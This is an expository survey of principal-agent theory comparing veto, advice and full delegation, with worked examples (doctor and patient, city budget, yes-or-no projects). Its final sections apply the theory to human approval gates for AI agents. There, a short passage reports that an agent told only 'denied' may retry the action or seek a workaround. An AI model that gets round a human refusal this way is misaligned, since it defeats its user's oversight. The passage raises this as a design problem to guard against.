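Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply the model to a patient who cannot prescribe for herself but can refuse what the doctor prescribes. The severity of her illness is θ, the action is the amount of treatment, and the default is no treatment. The doctor earns a margin on each unit of treatment and so wants to give more than θ. The patient pays part of the cost of each unit and so wants less than θ. Suppose the doctor wants θ + 0.1 and the patient wants θ − 0.1. The most informative equilibrium is then as follows.

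| Severity of illness | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Above 0.7 | Severity + 0.1 |

A patient with an illness of 0.15 gets the same treatment as one with an illness of 0.45. If the doctor could decide alone, he would prescribe 0.25 for the milder illness and 0.55 for the more serious one, but the patient would not trust either prescription enough to accept it. The doctor therefore overstates the milder illness and understates the more serious one.

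The patient gets too much treatment on average, and the treatment fits her illness poorly. In this example, average treatment is 0.105 above severity, while she wants it to be 0.1 below. The paper measures her loss as half the squared distance from the treatment she wants, so the excess accounts for a loss of 0.0210. The poor fit adds 0.0052, about a fifth of the total.

Health economists often assume that patients accept what the doctor recommends. On that assumption, one can measure the harm from doctors' financial incentives by how much extra treatment they give. Lubensky and Schmidbauer argue that this measure misses the harm from treatment that fits the patient poorly. In their model it does, but how much it misses is less certain. The 2016 paper says that the lost information may harm the patient more than the excess treatment does. But it also assumes that the two biases add up to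 no more than 0.25, and its own formula then limits the harm from lost information to about a third of the harm from excess treatment. The weaker claim in the 2018 abstract, that the loss "can be substantial", is easier to defend.

The separation also leads to an unusual argument for health insurance. Suppose the patient pays a fair premium in advance that halves her share of the cost of each unit of treatment. Her ideal moves from θ − 0.1 to θ − 0.05, which is closer to the doctor's. She is then willing to believe him about more illnesses, so he can prescribe exactly what he thinks right for any severity above 0.5, rather than only above 0.7. The loss from poor fit falls from 0.0052 to 0.0021.

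In this model, the average amount of treatment does not change when treatment costs the patient less, because she can only accept or refuse what the doctor proposes, and the average depends only on the doctor's margin. Lubensky and Schmidbauer point to studies in which patients' share of the cost had a fairly small effect on how much treatment they received. That fits the model, although the model starts with the patient already in the consulting room and so leaves out anyone who sees a doctor only because the visit has become cheaper.

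Raising the doctor's margin, by contrast, increases average treatment and makes his prescriptions less informative. If the insurer then passes the higher price on to patients by raising their share of the cost, the amount of treatment they want moves further from the amount he wants. They get no less treatment on average, but it fits their illnesses worse.

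## Veto, advice and full delegation compared

A principal who can only accept or reject an agent's proposals may end up worse off than if she had delegated the decision fully, because the agent adjusts its proposals to what she will accept. If it made the same proposals in both cases, she would do at least as well with a veto, since she could always accept. When the agent only advises, she is free to choose any action, which gives the agent even more reason to slant what it tells her.

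### Three expected losses

The model of the previous section, with squared losses and every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, puts numbers on this.

Under full delegation the agent always chooses θ + b, so the principal loses b². Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that under a veto with a default between b and 1 − 3b, outcomes in the most informative equilibrium are too high by b on average, with a variance of (4/3)b³. Her expected loss is therefore b² + (4/3)b³.

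Under advice, the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals θ lies in, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. If b is 0.1, there are at most two intervals. The agent reports "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the principal responds with the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. At θ = 0.3 the agent wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to move the boundary.

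In general, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or the agent would misreport near the boundary. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, and the most informative equilibrium uses the largest N that fits. An interval of length L contains θ with probability L, and the average squared error within it is L²/12. Adding up L³/12 over all the intervals gives

loss from advice = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

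The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths.

| Bias | Full delegation | Veto, default 0.4 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0027 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0113 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0507 | 0.0608 |

In the city budget example, the middle row corresponds to a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 10 million under full delegation, 10.6 million under a veto and 17.6 million under advice.

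Advice does worst in every row, and by the widest margin when the bias is small. For a small b, the principal's loss under advice is close to b/3, which shrinks much more slowly than b², her loss under full delegation. With a bias of only 0.01, she loses 0.0033 by taking advice and 0.0001 by letting the agent decide. Under advice the outcome is right on average, because she corrects for the bias, but it is less precise. Lubensky and Schmidbauer point out that outcomes under full delegation follow θ exactly but are too high, and that a veto has some of both faults.

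The agent ranks the three arrangements in the same order. An agent with a bias of 0.1 loses nothing under full delegation, 0.0013 under the veto and 0.0408 under advice.

### Why keeping a veto usually hurts

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal should let a better-informed agent decide rather than ask it for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

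With a middling default, a veto leaves the principal worse off than full delegation does. The threat of refusal pushes some outcomes down and others up, and the two effects cancel, so the average excess stays at b and the veto only adds noise. A veto also has little to prevent in this model, since an agent with full discretion never misses the principal's ideal by more than b. The increase in her loss is modest, at 7% when b is 0.05, 13% when b is 0.1, and 27% when b is 0.2.

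As Mylovanov restates Dessein's result, full delegation is better than a veto with default d whenever

b ≤ (1 − d)/3

The threshold is 0.2 (the largest bias in the table) with a default of 0.4, and 0.1 with a default of 0.7. The veto is better above the threshold, as long as the principal is not too risk-averse.

A veto can still help the principal when the conflict is large. Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice conveys nothing, so she does best to choose 0.5 every time, for a loss of 0.0833. Full delegation is better than that until the bias reaches about 0.289. Now suppose the bias is 0.3 and she has a veto with a default of 0.5. Refusing every proposal would hold her loss to 0.0833, but she can do better. The agent always wants more than she does, so she can safely believe it when it asks for less than the default. In one equilibrium, the agent gets its ideal whenever θ is below 0.2, and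 the outcome is 0.5 otherwise. Her loss is then 0.0687, compared with 0.0833 under advice and 0.0900 under full delegation.

Dessein's comparison depends on which veto equilibrium the two sides play. He used Krishna and Morgan's, which is the most informative but not the best for the principal. In Lubensky and Schmidbauer's alternative, the agent makes the same proposal for all the highest values of θ, which gives her a loss of b², the same as under full delegation. With a default of 0.4, this construction works for the biases of 0.05 and 0.1 in the table, but not when the bias is 0.2.

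At 0.2, however, their equilibrium conditions allow an even better equilibrium for the principal. The agent gets its ideal when θ is below 0.2, the outcome is the default of 0.4 when θ is between 0.2 and 0.35, and the agent proposes 0.7 for everything higher. The principal loses 0.0339, less than the 0.0400 she would lose by delegating fully. This equilibrium has the same weakness as the other alternative, because she must refuse anything above 0.7, so a slightly larger request would have to lower her estimate of θ sharply. Dessein's ranking stands if such beliefs are implausible, but a veto could match or beat full delegation if an organisation could establish them, for example through a firm custom of refusing large requests.

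### Projects that should not go ahead

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion from Dessein. In his model, a veto beats full delegation however large or small the disagreement between principal and agent, provided that the veto leads the agent to drop poor projects it would otherwise have carried out and that such projects are common enough. He had in mind managers who need approval for an investment and school districts that must put their spending to the voters.

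Marino's default was low and Dessein's was not, which was one explanation for the clash, but a low default is not enough by itself. With a default of 0 and a bias of 0.1 in the standard model, Lubensky and Schmidbauer's formula for the most informative equilibrium gives a loss of 0.0107, less than the 0.0113 in the table but more than the 0.0100 under full delegation.

They argue that which arrangement is better depends on the distribution of θ. They keep the same default and equilibrium but make some values of θ likelier than others. With a bias of 0.1 and a default of 0.4, the outcome under the veto is 0.4 whenever θ is between 0.3 and 0.4. An agent deciding alone would choose an outcome between 0.4 and 0.5 in those cases. Within this range, the principal's average loss is 0.0033 with the veto, about a third of the 0.0100 loss without it.

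When every θ is equally likely, it falls in this range only one time in ten, and the veto's disadvantages elsewhere outweigh the benefit. If θ falls there more than one time in four, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other values, the veto is better for the principal than full delegation. At one time in two, she loses 0.0078 with the veto and still 0.0100 under full delegation. Neither the agent nor the principal has to behave differently, because the agent knows θ and the principal's estimate after each proposal stays the same.

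In the city example, a veto is worth keeping if last year's budget is often slightly more than this year requires. In such years, the department would take a little extra if it had full control of its budget, but the risk of a veto deters it. Marino's poor projects are similar, because the principal also gains there when the agent leaves things as they are. How often the default is nearly right may matter more to the principal than how biased the agent is.

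### Yes-or-no projects

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank makes a loan, rather than decisions of degree, such as the size of a budget. The agent might be a loan officer, a division manager or a journal's referee. They found that much of the case against advice does not apply to yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose the principal gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one, and 40% of projects are good. The agent shares her gains and losses but gets a bonus b whenever a good project goes ahead. The agent sees a score s between 0 and 1 for each project. In the simplest version, the density of scores is 2s for good projects and 2(1 − s) for bad ones, so a high score is evidence that a project is good, but not proof.

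If the principal could see the score, she would accept projects scoring 0.6 or higher. An agent with a bonus of 0.5 recommends accepting those scoring 0.5 or higher. She does best to follow its recommendation, because projects above 0.5 are good two times out of three. She earns 0.15 on average, compared with 0.16 if she saw the scores herself. The agent cannot exaggerate by degrees when it can recommend only yes or no, so advice and full delegation produce the same decisions. A veto with rejection as the default also produces these decisions, since proposing a project then amounts to recommending it.

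This lasts until the bonus reaches 5, when the agent recommends everything that scores above 0.2 and the principal just breaks even. With a larger bonus, she is better off refusing every project, which she can do under either advice or a veto. Under full delegation, she would lose money.

The arrangements also differ when the principal has evidence of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues compare advice with a rule under which a project goes ahead only if both the principal and the agent vote for it. They note that the result is the same if the two vote one after the other, so the rule amounts to a veto held by an informed principal. They find that the principal always prefers advice to this veto.

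The agent is less careful when it has a veto than when it only gives advice. Under a veto, its vote matters only if the principal also votes yes, which she will do only if her own evidence is fairly good, so the agent can back weaker projects. Its advice matters only when her evidence is inconclusive, because with very good evidence she would accept anyway. The veto also prevents her from accepting a project the agent has turned down, however strong her own evidence.

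The loss occurs even without bias. Suppose half of all projects are good, the stakes are as before, and each side sees its own score. Under the veto, each side says yes if its score is at least one third, and the principal earns 0.296 on average. With advice, the agent recommends a project if its score is at least one half. The principal then accepts a recommended project if her own score is at least one quarter, and any other project if her score is at least three quarters. This earns her 0.313 on average. She does even better if the agent can give graded advice instead of a plain yes or no.

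Garfagnini and colleagues also consider a principal who delegates only when her own evidence is inconclusive. This form of delegation does exactly as well as yes-or-no advice and worse than graded advice.

### Disagreeing about two things at once

So far the agent has been biased in one direction, and more bias has made the principal worse off. In *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, Chiba and Leong (2023) let the principal and agent disagree both about which project to choose and about whether to do anything. In one example, a city asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. The adviser gains if the project succeeds but pays none of its cost.

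Suppose only one of two projects, a bridge or a pool, would succeed. Each is equally likely to be the successful one, and the adviser's evidence points to the right project 70% of the time. A successful bridge is worth 1 to both the city and the adviser, and a successful pool is worth 0.3 to the city. Both sides learn the cost before anyone decides.

Advice is useless here because the city would rather build the bridge even if the evidence favours the pool. A 30% chance of 1 is worth more than a 70% chance of 0.3. A veto limits the city to approving or rejecting the project that the adviser proposes, so his evidence can affect the result, but only if he is willing to propose the pool and it is cheap enough for the city to approve.

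An adviser who values the pool at 0.3, as the city does, proposes the bridge whatever the evidence, because the bridge is much more likely to be approved. If he values the pool at 2, he risks rejection and proposes whichever project the evidence favours. The city then does about 7% better than with advice, although this adviser's preferences are further from its own. If he values the pool at 12, he always proposes the pool, and a city with only a veto loses more than nine tenths of what it could have had by making the choice itself.

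Full delegation is the worst of the three here, because an adviser who pays nothing will always build something, whatever the cost. In a variant where he bears the same cost as the city, a veto does better than advice, and whether it also beats full delegation again depends on his bias in a complicated way. The exact figures apply only to a very stylised choice between two projects, but the mechanism is more general. An agent who worries about refusal proposes what will pass, and a preference for the less popular option can offset that.

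### What managers chose in an experiment

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, gave people a choice between taking advice and delegating. They ran the experiment at the University of Amsterdam in two waves, the first in 2014, with 466 participants in total. Each participant remained either a manager or a worker throughout and had a randomly chosen partner in every round.

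The manager had to get the right project out of three, A, B or C, but only the worker knew which of four situations held. In three of them, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C reversed these payoffs, and B gave them 80 each. The experimenters set the chance of this conflict at 25%, 40% or 60%.

The manager could either keep the decision and receive a message from the worker, or delegate the decision to the worker. Before delegating, she could rule out some projects, but she could not reverse the worker's choice afterwards. The experiment therefore tests restricted delegation, not a veto. Participants played 20 rounds of each arrangement before managers could choose between them. In the first ten rounds with a choice, managers decided as follows:

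| Chance of conflict | Kept the decision | Delegated, all 3 projects | Delegated, 2 projects | Delegated, 1 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 29% | 7% | 1% |
| 40% | 65% | 3% | 27% | 4% |
| 60% | 71% | 1% | 16% | 13% |

The fall in delegation from 37% to 29% was not statistically significant. But managers who delegated allowed fewer projects as conflict became more likely, from an average of 2.7 at the lowest chance of conflict to 1.6 at the highest. This follows the theory, in which a delegating manager should allow all three projects at the lowest chance, A and B at the middle one, and only A at the highest.

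Managers may have had good reason to keep the decision so often. In the earlier rounds, advice had earned them significantly more than delegation when the chance of conflict was 40%, with no significant difference at the other two levels. Workers nearly always told the truth when both sides wanted the same project, but when interests conflicted, they admitted it only 2% to 12% of the time. Because workers misled managers mainly when interests conflicted, their advice was worth more than in Crawford and Sobel's setting, where the agent has a constant bias and misleads all the time.

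In the second wave, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also removed the option to rule out projects, so managers who delegated had to delegate completely. Delegation fell from 35% to 15% when the chance of conflict was 40%, and from 29% to 6% when it was 60%. Many managers were apparently willing to hand over a decision only if they could first exclude the worst result. A veto would have offered some similar protection, but nobody in the experiment had one, so it is unknown how many would have kept it where Dessein would advise giving it up.

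### When each arrangement does best

Full delegation suits a principal whose agent knows much more than she does and has only a small bias, always in the same direction. It also requires that the agent never choose anything she would consider disastrous, which is guaranteed in the standard model but may not be true of real agents.

A veto is better for the principal than full delegation if the agent would otherwise carry out many projects that are not worth doing, or if the default is often close to what she wants. It also helps when their interests conflict so much that she learns nothing from the agent's advice, as long as the outcome is tolerable when she refuses.

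Advice is the best choice for a principal with good information of her own, because she can combine it with the agent's information and may accept an option the agent would have rejected. Advice is also the safest choice when the agent is so attached to one option that it would never propose another. If the principal knows nothing herself about a yes-or-no question, advice and a veto work equally well for her.

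A principal who can't tell how far to trust her agent has some reason to keep a veto rather than delegate fully. At a bias of 0.1, an unnecessary veto raises her loss by 13%, whereas under full delegation an agent who ignores the cost may spend any amount. That calculation leaves out the time she needs to review proposals. If she must consider hundreds a day, guarding against a small bias may not justify the time.

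## Choosing the default, and being bound by it

A principal can sometimes choose what happens if she rejects the agent's proposal. When the US Congress drafted the 2006 budget for the Department of Homeland Security, for example, it set aside $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors, but held back $160 million until its committees had approved a spending plan. The default, if the committees refused, was therefore $180 million.

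Mylovanov showed that if the agent always leans in the same direction, a principal who chooses the right default can use a veto to reproduce any outcome of constrained delegation, including the one best for her. He calls this the veto-power principle.

### A default of 0.9

In the standard model with a bias of 0.1, the best rule the principal could fix in advance is a ceiling of 0.9. The agent would hit this ceiling whenever θ is above 0.8, and in those cases θ averages 0.9, so the ceiling is right on average. A ceiling of 0.8 would be too low on average in the cases where the agent hit it, and a ceiling of 1 would be too high.

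Now suppose she sets no ceiling but has a veto with a default of 0.9. When θ is 0.5, the agent proposes 0.6, which is what it wants. She would prefer 0.5, but refusing would give her 0.9, so she accepts. The same reasoning holds for every proposal below 0.9. When θ is above 0.8, the agent would like more than 0.9, but she refuses any such request, so it gets the default.

The principal's refusals are credible. She would accept 0.95 only if she expected θ to be at least 0.925. The agent would gain from getting 0.95 whenever θ is above 0.825, and those values average only 0.9125, so she is right to refuse even if she thinks the agent asks for 0.95 whenever it would gain from getting it.

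Her expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.0087, which is 13% lower than the 0.0100 under full delegation. With a default of 0.4, the veto made her expected loss 13% higher than under full delegation.

In the city example, the council would have to commit to giving the department 90 million whenever it refuses the department's budget. The council would then have no reason to refuse a modest request, so the department would have no reason to disguise one, even though the arrangement looks like a reward for being refused.

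### Why the default has to be extreme

For any set of actions that the principal might have permitted in advance, she can make the highest one the default, approve any proposal from the set and refuse all others. The agent then has the same choice as under constrained delegation, because a proposal from outside the set results in the default, which is already in the set.

The principal must also be willing to approve. If a proposal is at or above what she wants, the default is at least as high, so refusing cannot help her. If a proposal is below what she wants, the agent chose it over the default even though the agent wants more than she does, so she must prefer it to the default too.

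If the default were less extreme, she would sometimes prefer it to the agent's proposal. With a default of 0.8, she would infer from an honest proposal of 0.85 that θ is 0.75, and she would refuse because 0.8 is closer to θ. The agent would then stop proposing honestly near the default, as it did with the default of 0.4. A default above 0.9 does less harm. If it is 1, the agent can get 1 by being refused, but her loss is still only 0.0093.

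The best default is 1 − b, where b is the agent's bias, so it becomes more extreme as the conflict shrinks. It is 0.8 for a bias of 0.2 and 0.95 for a bias of 0.05. The default moves this way because it also acts as a ceiling, and a principal with a less biased agent wants a ceiling that the agent seldom reaches. She also gains less from getting the default right. Compared with full delegation, the best default reduces her expected loss by 27% when the bias is 0.2 and by 7% when it is 0.05.

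### Why more choice after a refusal hurts

Mylovanov proves that the principal does worse if she can choose among several alternatives after refusing a proposal. To get her best outcome, she must give up the power to impose any of the actions that the agent is supposed to propose, except the highest.

Suppose the principal may impose either 0.9 or 0.5 after a refusal. She can now infer from an honest proposal of 0.6 that θ is 0.5, then refuse and impose 0.5. She would likewise overrule every other honest proposal between 0.5 and 0.7. The agent expects this, so it stops making those proposals.

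In one possible equilibrium, the agent pools its proposals as described earlier. The outcome is 0.5 when θ is between 0.4 and 0.5, 0.7 when θ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.9 when θ is above 0.7. The principal's loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0100, which cancels her entire gain from choosing the default. The agent's loss rises from 0.0027 to 0.0040. If the principal could impose any action, the agent's proposal would only be advice, and her loss would be 0.0308.

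Each time the principal overrules the agent, she does what is best for her at that moment, but she is harmed because the agent knows in advance that she will. A default she has chosen therefore binds her only if she cannot replace it with something better after seeing the proposal.

### Limits of the principle

The argument relies on the agent always wanting more than the principal, or always wanting less. Mylovanov's counterexample is an agent that wants θ/2 + 1/4, which is closer to the middle: 0.35 when θ is 0.2 and 0.65 when θ is 0.8. Suppose the principal wants the same result as letting the agent choose anything from one third to two thirds. She would refuse the proposal of 0.65 if the default were two thirds, which is closer to 0.8, and the proposal of 0.35 if the default were one third, which is closer to 0.2.

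A default of 0.5 seems to work in this example, although Mylovanov's working paper concludes that no default would. The principal and the agent both want 0.5 when θ is 0.5. With that default, every proposal in the range lies between the default and what the principal wants, so she approves it. She can refuse any proposal outside the range on the belief that θ is 0.5. The working paper also uses this default to reproduce full delegation with the same agent, and the abstract of Mylovanov's 2008 journal version claims only that a veto can achieve an optimal outcome. The example does show that an extreme default is wrong for an agent whose bias changes direction.

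A veto can lead to several results, whereas a ceiling usually leads to one. Lubensky and Schmidbauer found that this difference matters less when the default is well chosen. With a default of 0.9, every equilibrium gives 0.9 whenever θ is above 0.8, and Mylovanov's equilibrium is the best for both sides. Two parties can also write down what they expect of each other, as NASA and Congress did over how NASA should carry out the law that funded it.

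The most serious limit in practice is that the principal is bound by the default. In the model, the default takes effect only when θ is high, because the agent always makes a sensible proposal. If the agent failed to propose anything, the principal would get 0.9 whatever the value of θ, at an average loss of 0.243. One such failure in every hundred decisions would raise her average loss by about 0.0023 per decision, more than the 0.0013 reduction she gains by choosing this default over full delegation.

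She could also avoid the veto and impose the ceiling. Mylovanov gives two reasons she might not. One is that a veto requires her to specify only the default, while constrained delegation requires a full list of what is allowed, which can be hard to write when actions differ in more than size. The other is that a principal may be legally liable for what an agent appears to have authority to do. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after one of its members had issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. The society then required each opinion to have approval from someone who had not helped prepare it.

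### When the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts

The veto-power principle applies only if the agent's preferences depend on the facts. An agent like the salesman who always wants the sale picks his favourite from any permitted range whatever the facts are, so the principal learns nothing from his choice. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show that a principal may still learn from such an agent if she refuses at random.

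In their example, a policy maker can adopt a mild policy, adopt an aggressive one or keep things as they are (the default). Each new policy is right in one of two equally likely situations, and only her adviser knows which situation holds. She gains 1 from the right policy and loses 3 from the wrong one. In both situations, the adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and nothing from the default.

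If she judged each proposal on its merits, she would learn nothing and do best to keep the default, for a payoff of 0. If she instead commits to approving the mild policy always and the aggressive policy half the time, the adviser expects 1 from either proposal, so he may as well propose the right one. She gets 1 in the first situation and an average of 0.5 in the second, or 0.75 overall. No other rule that gives the adviser a reason to be truthful does better.

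Random refusal means that the adviser can ask for more only at a higher risk of getting nothing. Without randomness, the principal could not set that risk so that he is indifferent between asking for more and asking for less, and he would make the same proposal in both situations.

The same idea extends to a whole range of actions. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent values each action at its size and the default at 0. For the principal, the default is as bad as missing θ by 0.3. Under Hu and Lei's formula, her best rule includes the following:

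| θ | Agent proposes | Chance of approval | Agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 49% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 32% | 0.31 |

The larger proposals are slightly below θ. A small reduction in the action hardly hurts her, and it lets her refuse less often.

Hu and Lei prove that the best rule takes this form, with refusal as the only source of randomness, if the principal is more averse than the agent to risk among the new options. She should never randomize between two new actions, because a single action in between would be worth as much to the agent and more to her. Random refusal helps her most when refusal hurts the agent a lot and hurts her little.

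### The commitment that random refusal needs

When the adviser proposes the aggressive policy under this rule, the policy maker knows it is right and would gain 1 by approving it, but half the time she must refuse. With Mylovanov's default, she never has to act against her own judgement after seeing a proposal. This is why he warns that his principle does not extend to rules that involve chance.

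If the adviser expected her to give in, he would propose the aggressive policy every time. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) finds the same problem when an agent chooses which projects to propose. A principal who cannot commit to refusing an acceptable project has no bargaining power, so the agent proposes only its favourite and she accepts it.

The rule is also fragile because it works only if the adviser is exactly indifferent. If the aggressive policy were worth 2.1 to him, he would always propose it, and she would lose 0.5 on average. If it were worth 1.9, he would always propose the mild policy, and she would lose 1. In both cases she would do better by refusing everything. So she must know his preferences very precisely, though she doesn't need to know the facts.

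A computer program could keep such a commitment more easily than a person, since it can draw a random number and automatically refuse based on the result. But its user would have to leave the program in place even when it blocks an action she knows is good.

### When refusal means doing nothing

In most approval gates for AI agents, the default is that the command does not run if the user refuses. Nobody chose this default for its effect on what the agent proposes. For an agent that tends to do too much, the veto-power principle would call for the opposite, a default that does a great deal. As already noted, at a bias of 0.1, a default of 0 leaves the principal slightly worse off than full delegation.

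Doing nothing is the usual default, and it is also typically the least harmful result when the agent breaks down or proposes something absurd. The standard model leaves out this benefit because its agent never fails in these ways. The case for the gate therefore has to rest on the harm it prevents, rather than on the claim that it draws out the agent's knowledge as well as the best rule would.

A low default can be the best choice when the principal doesn't know how likely each situation is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst case. That rule always lets the agent keep a fairly low default and always forbids actions just above it. Beyond that gap, the agent may choose from a range with randomly drawn limits. The principal can implement the rule by announcing the bottom of the range, letting the agent decide whether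 to apply, and then approving or refusing the application by lottery.

With a bias of 0.5, their default is about 0.41 and the rule allows nothing between 0.41 and 0.59. The worst-case loss falls from 0.25 to 0.17. With a bias of 0.1, it falls by only about 0.01 per cent, so the rule is hardly worth using when the conflict is small. The rule also depends on the same commitment to random refusal.

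### Designing what happens after a no

Doing nothing can be unsafe. If an agent has moved half the records from one database to another when the user refuses the next step, neither database is complete. Hu and Lei assume that the default is worth the same to the principal whatever the facts, which would be false here. A better default would restore the original database, but someone would have to prepare for that before the user refused.

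European law also distinguishes between stopping and stopping safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces part of the EU's AI Act, says that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system should be able to interrupt it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

For single actions, the designer can often provide a milder substitute. A refused email can stay in the drafts folder, and a refused deletion can move the files to a holding area. These substitutes help the user, but a more attractive default also gives her more reason to refuse proposals close to it, and an agent that expects this has more reason to distort its proposals. When the only choice is an amount, such as how much an agent may spend on computing, a fixed limit in the software is simpler and gives the same result as Mylovanov's default.

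The wording of a refusal matters too, because an AI agent usually keeps working after one. Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) catalogues decisions developers face when building a harness, the program that turns a language model's replies into actions. Joshi recommends telling the model who or what refused and that the action did not take place, because a bare "denied" can prompt it to retry or look for a workaround. Joshi lists as an open question whether models still try the same action in another form. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes returning the approver's reason to the agent, which can pass it on to its user.

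### When nobody answers

A user who has gone to lunch has neither approved nor refused, so someone has to decide in advance what her silence means. Joshi describes three options. The software can refuse after a time limit, which keeps the work moving but answers on her behalf. It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to her but may stall the task. Or it can wait and send one reminder. Of the five harnesses Joshi could observe, four waited indefinitely. That count comes from one developer's notes, which lack versions and dates, so it gives only a rough idea of common practice.

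Waiting makes little sense when nobody is there to answer, as when a scheduled job runs overnight. Joshi recommends immediately refusing any action that would need approval and telling the model that nobody is present. The job's owner must then decide beforehand which actions the job may take without asking.

Other designs try to make waiting less disruptive. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the software stores the exact action awaiting approval, and the agent can work on other tasks while it waits. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each request a deadline, after which a "safe default" set by policy applies. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for groups of AI agents, a missing reply never counts as acceptance. When the wait expires, the question can go to the waiting agent's superior, along with the original request and the evidence so far.

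Software also needs to distinguish silence from refusal when it reports to the agent. Joshi describes a request that was still open when the program restarted. The program answered "cancel" as it shut down, which was then read as a refusal, although the user had made no decision. An agent that receives a false refusal may abandon an action its user would have approved.

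## When the agent does not know what will be accepted

The patient in the earlier example did not know how ill she was, but her doctor did. In the Oregon school votes, by contrast, voters knew how much they wanted to spend, while officials had to guess and often asked for too much. An agent who has to guess can offer several options at once, or propose something else after a refusal.

### One option or two

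Suppose the default is 0 and the agent wants 1. The agent's payoff is the size of the action, up to 1. The principal's ideal is 0.7 with probability 0.9 and 0.4 with probability 0.1, and only she knows which. She prefers actions closer to her ideal. She would therefore accept 1 if her ideal is 0.7, but nothing above 0.8 if it is 0.4.

| The agent offers | Ideal 0.7 | Ideal 0.4 | Agent's average payoff |
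|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | Takes 1 | Refuses | 0.90 |
| 0.8 alone | Takes 0.8 | Takes 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 or 1 | Takes 1 | Takes 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Takes 0.7 | Takes 0.4 | 0.67 |

The menu of 0.4 and 1 beats either single offer. A principal with an ideal of 0.7 is equally far from both options, so she is willing to take 1, and the agent could make her strictly prefer it by replacing 0.4 with 0.39. A principal with an ideal of 0.4 would have refused 1 alone, but she accepts 0.4 from the menu because it is her ideal.

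The menu works only because it has a gap in the middle. If the agent added 0.8, a principal with an ideal of 0.7 would choose that instead of 1, and the agent's payoff would fall to 0.76. The agent also needs to be fairly confident that the principal's ideal is not 0.4. If the probability of that ideal were above one third, the agent would do better to offer 0.8 alone.

### What belongs on the menu

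*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* works out the agent's best menu when the principal's ideal action could be anywhere in a range. The best menu depends on which ideals are more likely. Suppose her ideal is between 0 and 1 and the agent's payoff is still the size of the action.

| Her likely ideal | Best single offer | Payoff from it | Payoff from offering everything from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 three times as likely as near 1 | 0.85 | 0.385 | 0.417 |
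| All equally likely | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Near 1 three times as likely as near 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.583 |

If the agent removes everything between 0.4 and 0.6 from the full range, a principal with an ideal of 0.45 chooses 0.4, and one with an ideal of 0.55 chooses 0.6. When lower ideals are more likely, more principals move down than up, so the agent loses from this gap or any other. The best menu in the first row is therefore everything between the default and the agent's ideal. In the last row, more principals move up than down, so the agent gains from every gap and offers only 1.

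If the most common ideals are in the middle, as in a bell curve, the agent's best menu is usually a range from some minimum up to 1. Suppose the minimum is 0.6. Principals with ideals below 0.3 refuse, those between 0.3 and 0.6 take 0.6, and the rest take their ideal. If the agent lowers the minimum slightly, a few more principals accept, those with ideals just under 0.3, but the agent gets slightly less from everyone between 0.3 and 0.6. The best minimum balances the gain from the extra acceptances against this loss.

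A more cautious agent offers a larger menu. For example, if the agent's loss is the square of its distance from 1, offering 1 alone is never its best choice. If it adds 0.99 to the menu, it loses almost nothing when the principal picks 0.99 instead of 1, and she is noticeably less likely to refuse.

### Less choice for a principal who probably agrees

In the last row of the table, the principal is more likely to want something close to what the agent wants, yet she gets only one option. In Holmström's theory of delegation, a better-aligned party usually gets more freedom, because the party that sets the limits wants to use the other's knowledge and worries only about bias. Here the agent gains nothing from the principal's knowledge. It offers a choice only to avoid being refused, so it offers less when refusal is unlikely. For example, a salesman who earns more on expensive models would show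 fewer products to a customer who looks rich.

The paper's political example is the funding of the Iraq war in 2007. Congress first passed a bill that required US troops to withdraw by April 2008, and President Bush vetoed it. Congress then replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress, which left him more discretion. The case fits the theory, but it is a single case, and legislatures also give presidents discretion because the executive knows more. As the two sides grow further apart, that motive and the one in the theory have opposite effects on discretion, which makes the prediction hard to test.

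### A yes-or-no prompt and a choice of options

In the first row of the table, the agent's best single offer is 0.85, and the principal refuses it 54% of the time. Many of those refusals are wasteful. If her ideal is 0.3, for example, both sides would prefer 0.3 to the default, but she can only accept or refuse 0.85. When she can choose from the full range, she always gets her ideal, and the agent does better too.

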